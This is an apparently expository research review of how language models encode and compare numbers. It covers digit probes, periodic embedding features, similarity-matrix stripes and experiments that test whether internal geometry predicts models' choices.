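In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva started from Llama 3 8B's mistakes in addition. They gave it 5,000 sums of seven numbers and found that most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. Noise on a number line would mostly produce near misses such as 831 for 833, not 823 or 633.

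They then trained a probe for each digit that maps the hidden state to a point on a circle, with the ten digits evenly spaced and 9 next to 0. These probes recover a number's digits far better in base 10 than in most other bases. The comparison is a little unfair to small bases, because a number counts as correct only if every digit is correct. A number near 2,000 has eleven digits in base 2, so the 16% accuracy there could reflect about 85% accuracy on each digit. But bases 13 and 14 need only three digits and score 6%, so base 10 does stand out. The exception is base 5, at 67%, perhaps because a number's last decimal digits determine its last digits in base 5.

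The probes can't show that the digits lie on a circle. A weighted sum can map ten separate labels to any ten points, so the probes would also find a circle in a code that only identifies each digit.

An intervention gives more direct evidence about the model's own geometry. Levy and Geva gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, moved the hidden state to the opposite side of one digit's circle. This should shift that digit by 5, so changing the tens digit would turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and about half of its answers were close to it. A similar intervention based on a linear probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles evidently affect the model's answers, but changing one usually did not produce the intended number. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may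 also hold the number in other forms, or may have copied it elsewhere before layer 3.

### Waves in the number embeddings

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) first drew wide attention to the periods 2, 5 and 10 in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence varies at each period, to the embeddings of the number tokens in counting order. The transform had peaks at 2, 5 and 10. They also found that models use periodic features like these when they add.

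Later probes used this structure. An embedding table has only one vector for each number, so a probe tested on unseen numbers can't rely on memorisation and has to find a rule that extends to them. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built a probe that describes every number from 0 to 999 by a fixed set of sine and cosine waves. It identified unseen numbers almost perfectly in nearly all the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tested, and it beat linear, logarithmic and binary probes. Its accuracy was zero on shuffled embeddings.

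OLMo 2 32B was the exception, as its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern. It still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can add well without a strong wave pattern in its embeddings.

Štefánik and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to measure how closely the patterns in number embeddings agree across eight models from the same three families. In every pair of models, the similarity matrices for numbers matched better than those for random tokens, although some of the Phi models matched less well. All eight models also had the same 63 strongest frequencies. If one of these models has stripes in its embedding similarities, the others probably do too.

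None of this shows that the waves encode digits. A set of waves that includes long periods can describe a smooth number line as well as a repeating pattern, so if a sinusoidal probe succeeds, that is evidence of regular structure but not specifically of a period of 10.

### A spike is a stripe in another form

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, asked what a peak in the spectrum implies. If *e*(*n*) is the embedding of the number *n* and *N* is 1,000, the strength of the wave at frequency ν = 1/*T*, called its power, is

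$$P(\nu) = \frac{1}{N}\left\lVert \sum_{n} \exp(-2\pi i n\nu)\; e(n) \right\rVert^2$$

A spike at period *T* is a value of *P* that stands out from its neighbours. Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including large transformers, other kinds of language model and word embeddings that predate transformers. They even found them in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

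This matters for similarity matrices because the spectrum and the stripes hold the same information. By a standard identity, the average dot product of all pairs with difference *d* is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} e(n)\cdot e(n+d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_\nu P(\nu) \cos(2\pi\nu d)$$

where *n* + *d* wraps around from 999 to 0. A spike at period 10 therefore raises the average similarity along the lines at differences of 10, 20 and so on. Whatever a spike fails to show about a model, a stripe in its embedding similarities fails to show too.

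Fu and colleagues proved that a spike at period *T* is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to recover the remainder. Without power at period *T* or its harmonics, the average embedding is the same for every remainder, so no linear probe that relies on those averages can beat guessing. But for any amount of power, there are embeddings on which no linear classifier does much better than guessing.

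Their proof places the numbers along a single line:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor$$

Here *A* sets how far apart the remainders are, and *B* sets how far each group of *T* consecutive numbers is from the next. With *T* = 10, *A* = 1 and *B* = 10, the formula gives *e*(*n*) = *n*, the ordinary number line. Numbers ending in 0 have an average position of 495 and those ending in 9 an average of 504, so there is some power at period 10. But the last digits cycle from 0 to 9 repeatedly along the line, and a linear classifier with ten classes can divide the line into at most ten labeled intervals, so its accuracy can't exceed 10.9%.

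The theorem concerns the amount of power, not how far a spike stands out. Under the proof's condition, the power at period 10 can exceed the power at neighbouring periods by at most about 23%. The evidence that a tall spike can mislead comes from the experiments.

### The same spikes with and without readable digits

Fu and colleagues trained several networks of roughly 300 million parameters or fewer on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They fitted linear probes to predict remainders from the number embeddings and scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification, however many classes there are.

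The transformer scored 96 for odd or even and 85 for the last digit. Gated DeltaNet, a recent kind of recurrent network, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed at chance on every remainder even though its power at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. In the LSTM's embeddings, numbers with the same last digit were spread so widely along some directions that groups with different last digits overlapped. The spike at period 10 still appears because it reflects an average over 100 numbers with each last digit, whereas the probe classifies each number separately. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to the previous layer's output instead of replacing it, gave the LSTM some of the missing structure.

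The researchers also altered the transformer's training text to find out which information it needs. The spikes looked almost the same in every version, but the scores for the last digit varied widely.

| Change to the training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers per sequence | 53.0 |
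| Windows of eight tokens | 51.7 |
| One number per sequence | 45.0 |
| Windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged between sequences | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, drawn by overall frequency | chance |

The last version destroys every connection between a number and its surroundings, so the remaining spikes can come only from how common each number is. Round numbers are common in text, so a model that recorded little about numbers except their frequency could rate 300 and 400 as similar without doing the same for 347 and 447. Its "stripes" would be rows of dots at round numbers, which could easily look continuous in a picture of a million cells.

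With the original text, the transformer learned remainders for only some divisors. It scored 63.5 for 5 and 34.9 for 4, but close to chance for 3, 7 and 9. The score for 5 is lower than the score for 10, even though the last digit determines the remainder in both cases. This is possibly because a linear probe for 5 has to group 3 with 8, and their embeddings may be far apart.

Nothing about quantity makes remainders after division by 10 more useful than remainders after division by 7, so the preference must come from the way people write and use numbers. Fu and colleagues found the same dependence on notation when they trained models from scratch on only six-digit addition. The embeddings perfectly separated the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and for 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, which is not a product of smaller numbers that share no common divisor, the probes did no better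 than chance.

The way the tokenizer splits numbers also mattered. When numbers had up to nine digits and each token held three digits, every output token was a sum modulo 1,000, and the models learned clean remainders. The probes stayed near chance when every number fit in one token, where the task didn't require remainders. Stripes from periodic features would therefore still reflect decimal notation, although the model could produce them without comparing characters.

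### Periodic features for things without digits

Questions about months provide the clearest case of periodic features without shared characters. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model added 6 and 8 to get 14, then converted 14 to February, rather than moving around a circle of twelve months as they had expected.

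They established this by swapping part of the hidden state between prompts at layer 18. When they moved it from "6+8=" to a question about months, the model tended to answer February, and when they moved it from the months question to an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. In the second experiment, the probability of 114 also rose and sometimes passed that of 14. The features that carried the sum had periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, so two numbers that are 100 apart have the same position on all six circles. A stripe at 100 would appear in a model's answers as this kind of confusion between 14 and 114. The months question gave its numbers as "six" and "August", neither of which contains a digit.

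The model's addition depended mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the feed-forward part of layer 18. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in that part cut it only to 86%. Two of the 28 tracked parity. When Feucht and colleagues removed only those two, probability moved from the right answer to the neighbouring numbers, which have the wrong parity. Comparing numbers character by character would not explain this shift.

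These experiments concern sums in one model, and no one has shown that the same features affect its similarity ratings. A model can also represent remainders without using them well. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on arithmetic, in which probes could read the last digit of each number in a two-number sum but could barely read the last digit of the answer.

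Periodic shapes are also hard to attribute to a particular quantity. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) fitted shapes such as helices to quantities involved in two-digit arithmetic, including digits, carries and sums, in three models. They then removed the directions that encode related quantities and fitted the shapes again. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the evidence for the shape did not increase, and they concluded that the shape came from a related quantity. Some of these results were likely from the start, because one quantity often determines another. The problem is worse for stripes, because the last digit and the remainder after division by 10 are the same variable, so removing directions cannot separate them.

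### Diagonals in grids of addition problems

Studies of arithmetic often contain grids that look like similarity matrices but show something different. In a grid of addition problems, the axes are the two numbers being added, and each cell shows a measurement for one problem, such as a neuron's activity. A diagonal line in this grid can mark problems with equal sums, such as 20 + 30, 21 + 29 and 22 + 28, whereas a stripe in a similarity matrix marks pairs of numbers with equal differences.

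If the rows and columns are both numbered from the bottom-left corner, lines of equal difference rise to the right and lines of equal sum fall to the right. Many plots put the first row at the top, which reverses the two directions, so you can't identify the pattern from the slope alone. The quickest check is to compare two cells on the same line and see whether the sum or the difference of their row and column numbers stays the same.

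Horizontal and vertical stripes in these grids come from neurons that respond to only one of the numbers. Feucht and colleagues describe a neuron with one part that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, which gives horizontal stripes. Another part responds when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on, which gives vertical stripes. Neither set of stripes shows which numbers the model treats as similar.

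### Stripes from a curve in too few dimensions

Lines beside the diagonal can also appear when neither digits nor remainders are involved. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model must track how many characters the current line contains, a number that appears nowhere in the text. For counts from 1 to 150, the average hidden states formed a twisting curve, and six directions accounted for 95% of its variation.

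Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each count and plotted its response to all the others. The plot had the expected band along the diagonal, but also two faint bands on each side of it. The cosine similarities between the average hidden states had the same pattern, falling below zero as the difference between counts grew and then rising above zero again. The researchers call this ringing, after a similar effect in signal processing.

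Ringing follows from a shortage of dimensions. Ideally, to keep 150 counts distinct, each count's vector would be similar to its near neighbours and perpendicular to all the rest, but this takes many dimensions. With only a few, the best approximation keeps the strongest waves in the ideal pattern and drops the others, so as two counts get further apart, their similarity falls below zero and then rises again.

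A circle of 150 points in five dimensions makes this concrete. If the ideal peak is very narrow, the best approximation gives two points separated by an angle θ on the circle a similarity of about

$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}$$

This is 1 for identical points and 0 for points 30 steps apart. It drops to −0.25 at about 44 steps, returns to 0 at 60 and rises to 0.2 at 75. The last rise would look like a faint stripe, although the ideal pattern had none.

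Gurnee and colleagues got the same effect from a simulation without a language model. They confined 100 points to a sphere in six dimensions, let each one attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel the rest, and found two extra bands in the resulting similarities.

Ringing could explain lines in matrices that come from hidden states, including the lines in the integer probe's predictions. It is a less natural explanation for stripes in ratings, because the faint extra similarities it produces need not affect the model's output. In the line-breaking task, they had little effect on the attention mechanism.

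The position of the lines should distinguish ringing from decimal stripes in most cases. The spacing of ringing depends on the number of dimensions and the width of the main band, and there is no reason for it to be exactly 10 or 100. The main band in Claude also widened as the counts grew, so ripples beside such a band should spread out too, while decimal stripes stay parallel to the diagonal.

### Tests that separate the explanations

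Ringing is unlikely to cause stripes at multiples of 10 or 100. They could appear because the model compares characters or because it uses periodic features, meaning smooth circles that follow a number's value. The tests below would help to decide between the two.

| Test | If the model compares characters | If it has periodic features | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from 299 to 300 | Similarity collapses | No change | Partly: blocks in two models' ratings |
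| Lines of slope 10, as with 23 and 234 | Present | Absent | No |
| Similarity beside a stripe, as with 785 and 682 to 684 | Flat | Rises and falls | No |
| Parity | No effect | Numbers of equal parity are more similar | In embeddings and neurons, not in ratings |
| Number words | Stripes follow the spelling of the words | Same stripes as for digits | With probes, not with ratings |
| Other bases | Stripes at powers of the base | Stripes stay at multiples of 10 | Yes, but with a confound |

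The lines of slope 10 are the most distinctive prediction of edit distance, because they depend on digits that have moved by one place. Neither a circle for the whole number nor one for a single digit produces them. The lines between two-digit and three-digit numerals could also come from a code that aligns digits from the left, since 23 and 234 start with the same two digits. The fainter lines among three-digit numerals would be harder to explain without edit distance, since pairs such as 123 and 234 share the digits 23 in different positions.

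Well-chosen number words would be a good test of whether stripes come from spelling. The English words for 45 and 65 both end in "five", so they share characters as well as a remainder when divided by 10. The French words for 75 and 85, "soixante-quinze" (sixty-fifteen) and "quatre-vingt-cinq" (four-twenties-five), are a better pair because the numbers differ by 10 but their names have no word in common. A stripe that included this pair would be very unlikely to come from spelling.

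Evidence from number words suggests that models encode more than a number's characters. Levy and Geva found signs that their digit probes, trained on numerals, also worked on number words. Štefánik and colleagues fitted a sinusoidal probe to nine of the words from "one" to "ten" at a time and tested whether it could identify the word left out. It succeeded for five to eight of the ten words, depending on the model.

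The test in other bases does not settle whether the model treats numbers as strings. The ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected in bases 4 and 8 followed edit distance between the written numerals, which seems to favour strings. But if a model misread the numerals as decimals, periodic features of the decimal numbers would also produce stripes wherever the written last digits match.

Several of the tests need no new queries, because the million ratings for each model already include 299 with 300, 123 with 234, and every pair beside a stripe. Researchers could add cosine terms for each period to the regression, along with separate terms for a match in the units, tens and hundreds digits. These terms overlap, but the regression could still tell them apart, since a correlation of 0.71 leaves half of each pattern's variance unshared.

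## Does the geometry predict how models judge and compare quantities?

Marjieh and colleagues tested whether string-like structure in a similarity matrix matters in practice by giving their six models a task in which closeness in value and closeness in spelling lead to different answers.

### The test-tube experiment

In one problem, the required concentration of a compound is about 785 parts per million (ppm). One test tube contains 685 ppm and another 791 ppm, and the model has to reply with the concentration most similar to the required one. The right answer is 791, but a model that relied on spelling might choose 685, which differs from 785 in only one character.

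The researchers built each problem from a target with random digits, such as 331. The string-like option is the target with 1 subtracted from its first digit (231). The number-like option keeps the first digit and replaces the others with digits that occur in neither of the other two numbers (357). They built five-digit problems the same way, for example the target 25337 with the options 15337 and 26886. After removing duplicates from 10,000 draws of each length, they had 6,474 three-digit and 9,995 five-digit problems. They gave the models each problem twice, once with the options in each order.

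Under these rules, the string-like option is always 100 away from a three-digit target, while the number-like option is 2 to 88 away and so is always the right answer. The margin can be narrow, as when the target is 999 and the options are 899 and 911. With five digits, the string-like option is 10,000 away and the number-like option is 112 to 8,888 away. The relative margins are about the same, so the longer problems aren't much harder numerically. But digit overlap favours the wrong option more strongly, because the right one shares only one digit in five with the target instead of one in three.

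| Model | Wrong answers, three digits | Wrong answers, five digits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8b | 36.86% | 47.03% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

These figures are averages over the two orders. The other three models fell between Llama-3.1-70b and GPT-4o, whose 0.02% is two or three wrong answers out of 12,948. Marjieh and colleagues conclude that the tension between numbers and strings can affect a realistic decision, and that models differ in how much such a context suppresses it.

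### Other ways to get the same errors

With only two options, every wrong answer is the string-like one, so we can't tell from the error rate alone what caused the errors. A model that guessed on every problem would be wrong 50% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8b's error rate of 47.03% is close to that. A model that solved some problems and guessed on the rest would get about half of its guesses wrong. Llama-3.1-8b's results therefore also fit a model with no string bias that guesses on 74% of the three-digit problems and 94% of the five-digit ones. An average error rate well above 50% would rule out guessing, but no model had one.

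A model that always chose the first test tube would also average 50% over the two orders, and the Llama models' answers did depend partly on order. Marjieh and colleagues reply that a general preference for one position would affect three-digit and five-digit problems equally. But a model may fall back on position only when it can't work out the answer, and long numbers could make that more common. Yuchi and colleagues asked models which of two numbers was larger, with one in scientific notation, and found both parts of this pattern. Models' answers generally got worse as the numbers got longer, although neither option had a misleading spelling. Two of the models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always gave the second number, whichever was larger.

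The string-like option is also lower than both the target and the number-like option in every problem. A model that leaned towards the lower concentration would therefore make the same errors as one with a string bias. The prompt gives some reason to lean that way, because it calls the target a "required dosage" and exceeding a dose can be dangerous. Marjieh and colleagues could check this with the answers they already have. The number-like option is above the target in a little under half of the problems, and the errors should be concentrated in those problems if models are avoiding an overdose.

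Even a confirmed preference for 685 wouldn't show that the model compares characters, because smooth periodic features also make numbers that are 100 apart similar. With five-digit numbers, tokenisation may add to the effect. If the tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, 25337 becomes "253" and "37", and 15337 becomes "153" and "37". The wrong option then shares a whole token with the target, which never happens in the three-digit problems.

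A few changes to the problems would separate most of these explanations:

- Replace 685 with 692, which is nearly as far from 785 but shares no digits with it. If errors are just as common, shared digits aren't the cause. This is the most important control, because it also measures how often a model fails without any misleading spelling.
- Replace 685 with 885, so that the string-like option is the higher one. A string bias should survive this change, and a preference for low doses should not.
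- Count a string-like choice only if the model makes it in both orders, which removes errors that depend purely on position.
- Replace the dosage with something that has no safe direction, such as the length of a plank.

### GPT-4o's ratings and its choices

The rating matrix did not predict the models' choices. Edit distance alone explains about 36% of the variance in GPT-4o's ratings, compared with 11% for Llama-3.1-70b, so GPT-4o should have made more errors. But Llama-3.1-70b made hundreds of times as many errors as GPT-4o on the three-digit problems and about 46 times as many on the five-digit ones.

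The mismatch is even larger when we convert the explained variance into weights. String similarity gets about 0.58 of the total weight for GPT-4o and roughly 0.2 for Llama-3.1-70b. A model that chose by GPT-4o's mixture would pick the string-like option in almost every three-digit problem, because the right option's advantage in ratio is too small to outweigh the extra shared digit. A model that chose by Llama's mixture would do so in only a minority of them. However, GPT-4o's actual error rate is lower than Llama's.

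Two differences between the tasks could explain this. The rating prompt doesn't indicate what the numbers mean, whereas the test-tube prompt mentions concentrations, units and a dosage, and GPT-4o may be better at using that context. The model also rates one pair at a time, while the choice puts 685 and 791 side by side, which makes it obvious that only one of them is close.

A regression over half a million pairs is also a poor guide to particular triplets, but it isn't needed here because the matrix already contains each model's ratings for both options in every three-digit problem, such as 785 with 685 and 785 with 791. Comparing the two ratings would show which option the model rated as more similar, and this could be checked against the option it later chose. Marjieh and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would be the most direct test of whether the geometry predicts decisions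 and would require no new queries.

### Magnitudes that models hold but don't use

There is better evidence for the opposite mismatch, in which hidden states contain the right information but the answers are wrong. Yuchi and colleagues' probes on Mistral-7B recovered numbers in artificial prompts with a typical error of 2.3%, which would be precise enough to tell that 785 is closer to 791 than to 685. But the same model did no better than chance at picking the larger of two numbers written in different notations.

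The table gives the percentage of 1,600 such comparisons that each model got right. The probe identifies the larger number from the hidden states. The last two columns show results from two kinds of fine-tuning.

| Model | Model's answer | Probe | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.81 | 95.62 | 86.69 | 89.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.19 | 97.38 | 84.06 | 95.19 |
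| Llama-2-7B | 50.81 | 98.44 | 94.44 | 94.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.06 | 94.81 | 96.44 | 95.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.00 | 96.44 | 95.69 | 99.31 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.44 | 93.50 | 87.75 | 90.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00 | 98.88 | 96.19 | 99.00 |

Larger models did much better. GPT-4.1 was right 94.19% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 92.12%, though outsiders can't probe either model. The mixed notation also causes difficulty, since models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

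Some of the failures come from the prompt rather than from how the models handle numbers. Each question followed a single worked example, and when the researchers swapped the two numbers in that example, Llama-2-7B switched to choosing the number in the other position in every answer. With up to five examples, every model improved and most of the preference for one position disappeared. The small models still did little better than chance when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini got 75% to 85% of those cases right.

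Across the seven open models, the probe accuracies in the table only weakly predict how accurately the models themselves answer, with a correlation of about 0.45. Llama-2-7B has one of the highest probe accuracies but nearly the lowest answer accuracy. Yuchi and colleagues found a strong correlation when they used probes on only the first three layers, and they suggest that information has to be available early for later layers to use it. This explanation is tentative because there are only seven models, some of them related, but it fits Cacioli's finding that changing the magnitude direction affects comparisons mainly in early layers.

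To test whether better representations produce better answers, the researchers fine-tuned each model in two ways. The first used the ordinary loss for predicting the answer. The second added the loss of a probe that reads the larger number from the hidden state:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}$$

Because the model and the probe are trained together, the extra term pushes the model to make the comparison easier to read. Ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 57.33% to 91.61%, and adding the extra term raised it to 94.83%. For Mistral-7B and the two Qwen-based models, the extra term removed more than two-thirds of the errors left by ordinary fine-tuning. The changes for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are small enough to be due to chance.

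Yuchi and colleagues take this as evidence that better knowledge leads to better answers. But the probe is trained to predict which number is larger, and that is also the answer to the question, so the extra term may help only because it trains the model on the answer twice. A loss that rewards accurate magnitudes for the individual numbers is a better test of whether the geometry matters, and it brought no improvement. The researchers think this is because the magnitudes were already accurate. If so, imprecision wasn't what held the models back.

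Geometry can also fail to predict behaviour when a model can't follow instructions. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* reports that the base version of Llama-3-8B spaces numbers as logarithmically as the instruction-tuned version, but scores 50% on comparisons because it can't follow the instruction.

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Units make it possible to see which features of two quantities a model's choice depends on. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), the researchers asked seven open models questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. If the numerals are $r_1$ and $r_2$ and the sizes of the units are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the correct answer depends on the sign of

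$$m = (\log_{10} r_1 - \log_{10} r_2) + (\log_{10} s_1 - \log_{10} s_2)$$

In this example the numerals contribute 1.96 and the units −2, so *m* is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger. Accuracy depended strongly on this margin. The small model Qwen3-4B-Base was always right when one length was 10 to 100 times the other, but only 75% to 79% of the time when the lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other.

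The researchers then used regressions on different sets of cues to predict how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other. The table gives the R² for lengths in metric units, over all test questions and over those where the two lengths are within a factor of 1.6 of each other.

| Cues | All questions | Close questions |
|---|---|---|
| The margin *m* | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Log difference of the numerals and of the units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
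| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Whether each log difference exceeds certain thresholds | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| First digits and digit counts, with the unit thresholds | 0.720 | 0.160 |

The thresholded log differences predicted the model's preferences much better than digit-based cues did, especially on close questions. On those questions, the best set of digit-based cues, first digits without digit counts, reached only 0.186. The model therefore isn't just comparing first digits or numeral lengths.

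This is weaker evidence for a logarithmic number line than it seems. On close questions, the log differences explain almost nothing (0.063), while which numeral and which unit is larger explains 0.763. The larger numeral is the same on any scale, so the result would be the same if the model spaced numbers evenly. This suggests that the model adds up two rough cues instead of converting both quantities to the same unit. When two lengths in different units are nearly equal, the larger numeral usually comes with the smaller unit, so the cues conflict and the model's preference depends largely on which one it weights more heavily.

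Experiments that changed the model's hidden states support this account only moderately. When the researchers replaced the parts that encode the two differences with the same parts taken from other questions, the model gave the answer implied by the new values 89% of the time. The figure was 81% when they replaced the parts that encode each quantity's overall size, and chance would be 50%.

These results don't directly explain the choice between 685 and 791, because the digit-based cues didn't include shared digits or edit distance, and the task was to pick the larger quantity, not a similar one. The study is more useful as an example of the controls that the test-tube experiment lacks. When the researchers swapped the two quantities, Qwen3-4B-Base chose the same quantity in 93.9% of cases. They also had it answer with the letters A and B, assigned both ways round, and accuracy still fell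 for close quantities.

They also looked at a few answers from a reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. Asked about 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and compared the results. For 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm, it also wrote that the second was a tiny fraction of a millimetre. A model that writes out a conversion like this can get the right answer whatever its initial preference, so similarity ratings may predict its decisions even less well.

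### How much of the hidden geometry does behaviour reveal?

The number experiments compare ratings with choices, or hidden states with answers. The best evidence on how a model's similarity judgments relate to the similarities among its hidden states comes from words. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 5,000 common English nouns in eight instruction-tuned models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

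The researchers collected behavioural data with two tasks. In the forced-choice task, the model saw one noun with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. Over 313 rounds, each noun appeared once with every other noun. In the free-association task, the model named five words that came to mind, and repeated this 126 times for each noun. The researchers counted two nouns as similar if they led to similar sets of responses. They then correlated these similarities with those between the nouns' hidden states and with those from several comparison measures.

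| Source of the similarities | Mean correlation with hidden states |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText, an older set of word vectors | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.43 means that a model's own choices account for about 18% of the variance in its hidden-state similarities. On average, only one of the five nouns closest to a given noun by forced choice was also among the five closest by hidden state. Other models' hidden states predicted these similarities far better than the model's own behaviour did. When Schiekiera and colleagues predicted the similarities of new words from the other models and the two sets of word vectors, they reached an average R² of 0.569, and adding the behavioural data raised it only to 0.587.

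Forced choice did much better than free association, probably because the model chose from the same set of responses for every noun. Free association produced many different words, so the responses to two nouns often overlapped little even when the nouns were related. Some of the remaining gap is probably noise, since the model judged each pair of nouns only once in each direction. The correlation also varied with the text around the noun when the researchers recorded its hidden state, from 0.35 for sentences from the web to 0.46 for the task's own instructions.

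These results don't necessarily apply to numbers. Numbers have a much simpler order than nouns, and a rough magnitude scale appears in both ratings and hidden states, so the match could be closer. Schiekiera and colleagues also didn't test direct ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, the results make it risky to infer a model's internal geometry from its rating matrix. Marjieh and colleagues fitted their probes to the two theoretical distances rather than to the model's ratings, so the probes don't show whether the ratings match the geometry. The missing experiment would compute the distances between Llama-3.1-8b's hidden states for the numerals 0 to 999 and correlate them with the ratings the model has already given.

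Embedding models are the only case where the geometry directly determines the model's judgments, because the similarity between two vectors is the model's output. If these similarities reflect how numbers are spelled, so will the results of a search system that ranks texts by them. Of the 24 models Opitz and Michail tested, EmbeddingGemma, a small model from Google, showed one of the strongest associations between similarity and spelling, and one of the weakest between similarity and numerical distance. A search for a 785 ppm solution with such a model could well rank 685 above 791.
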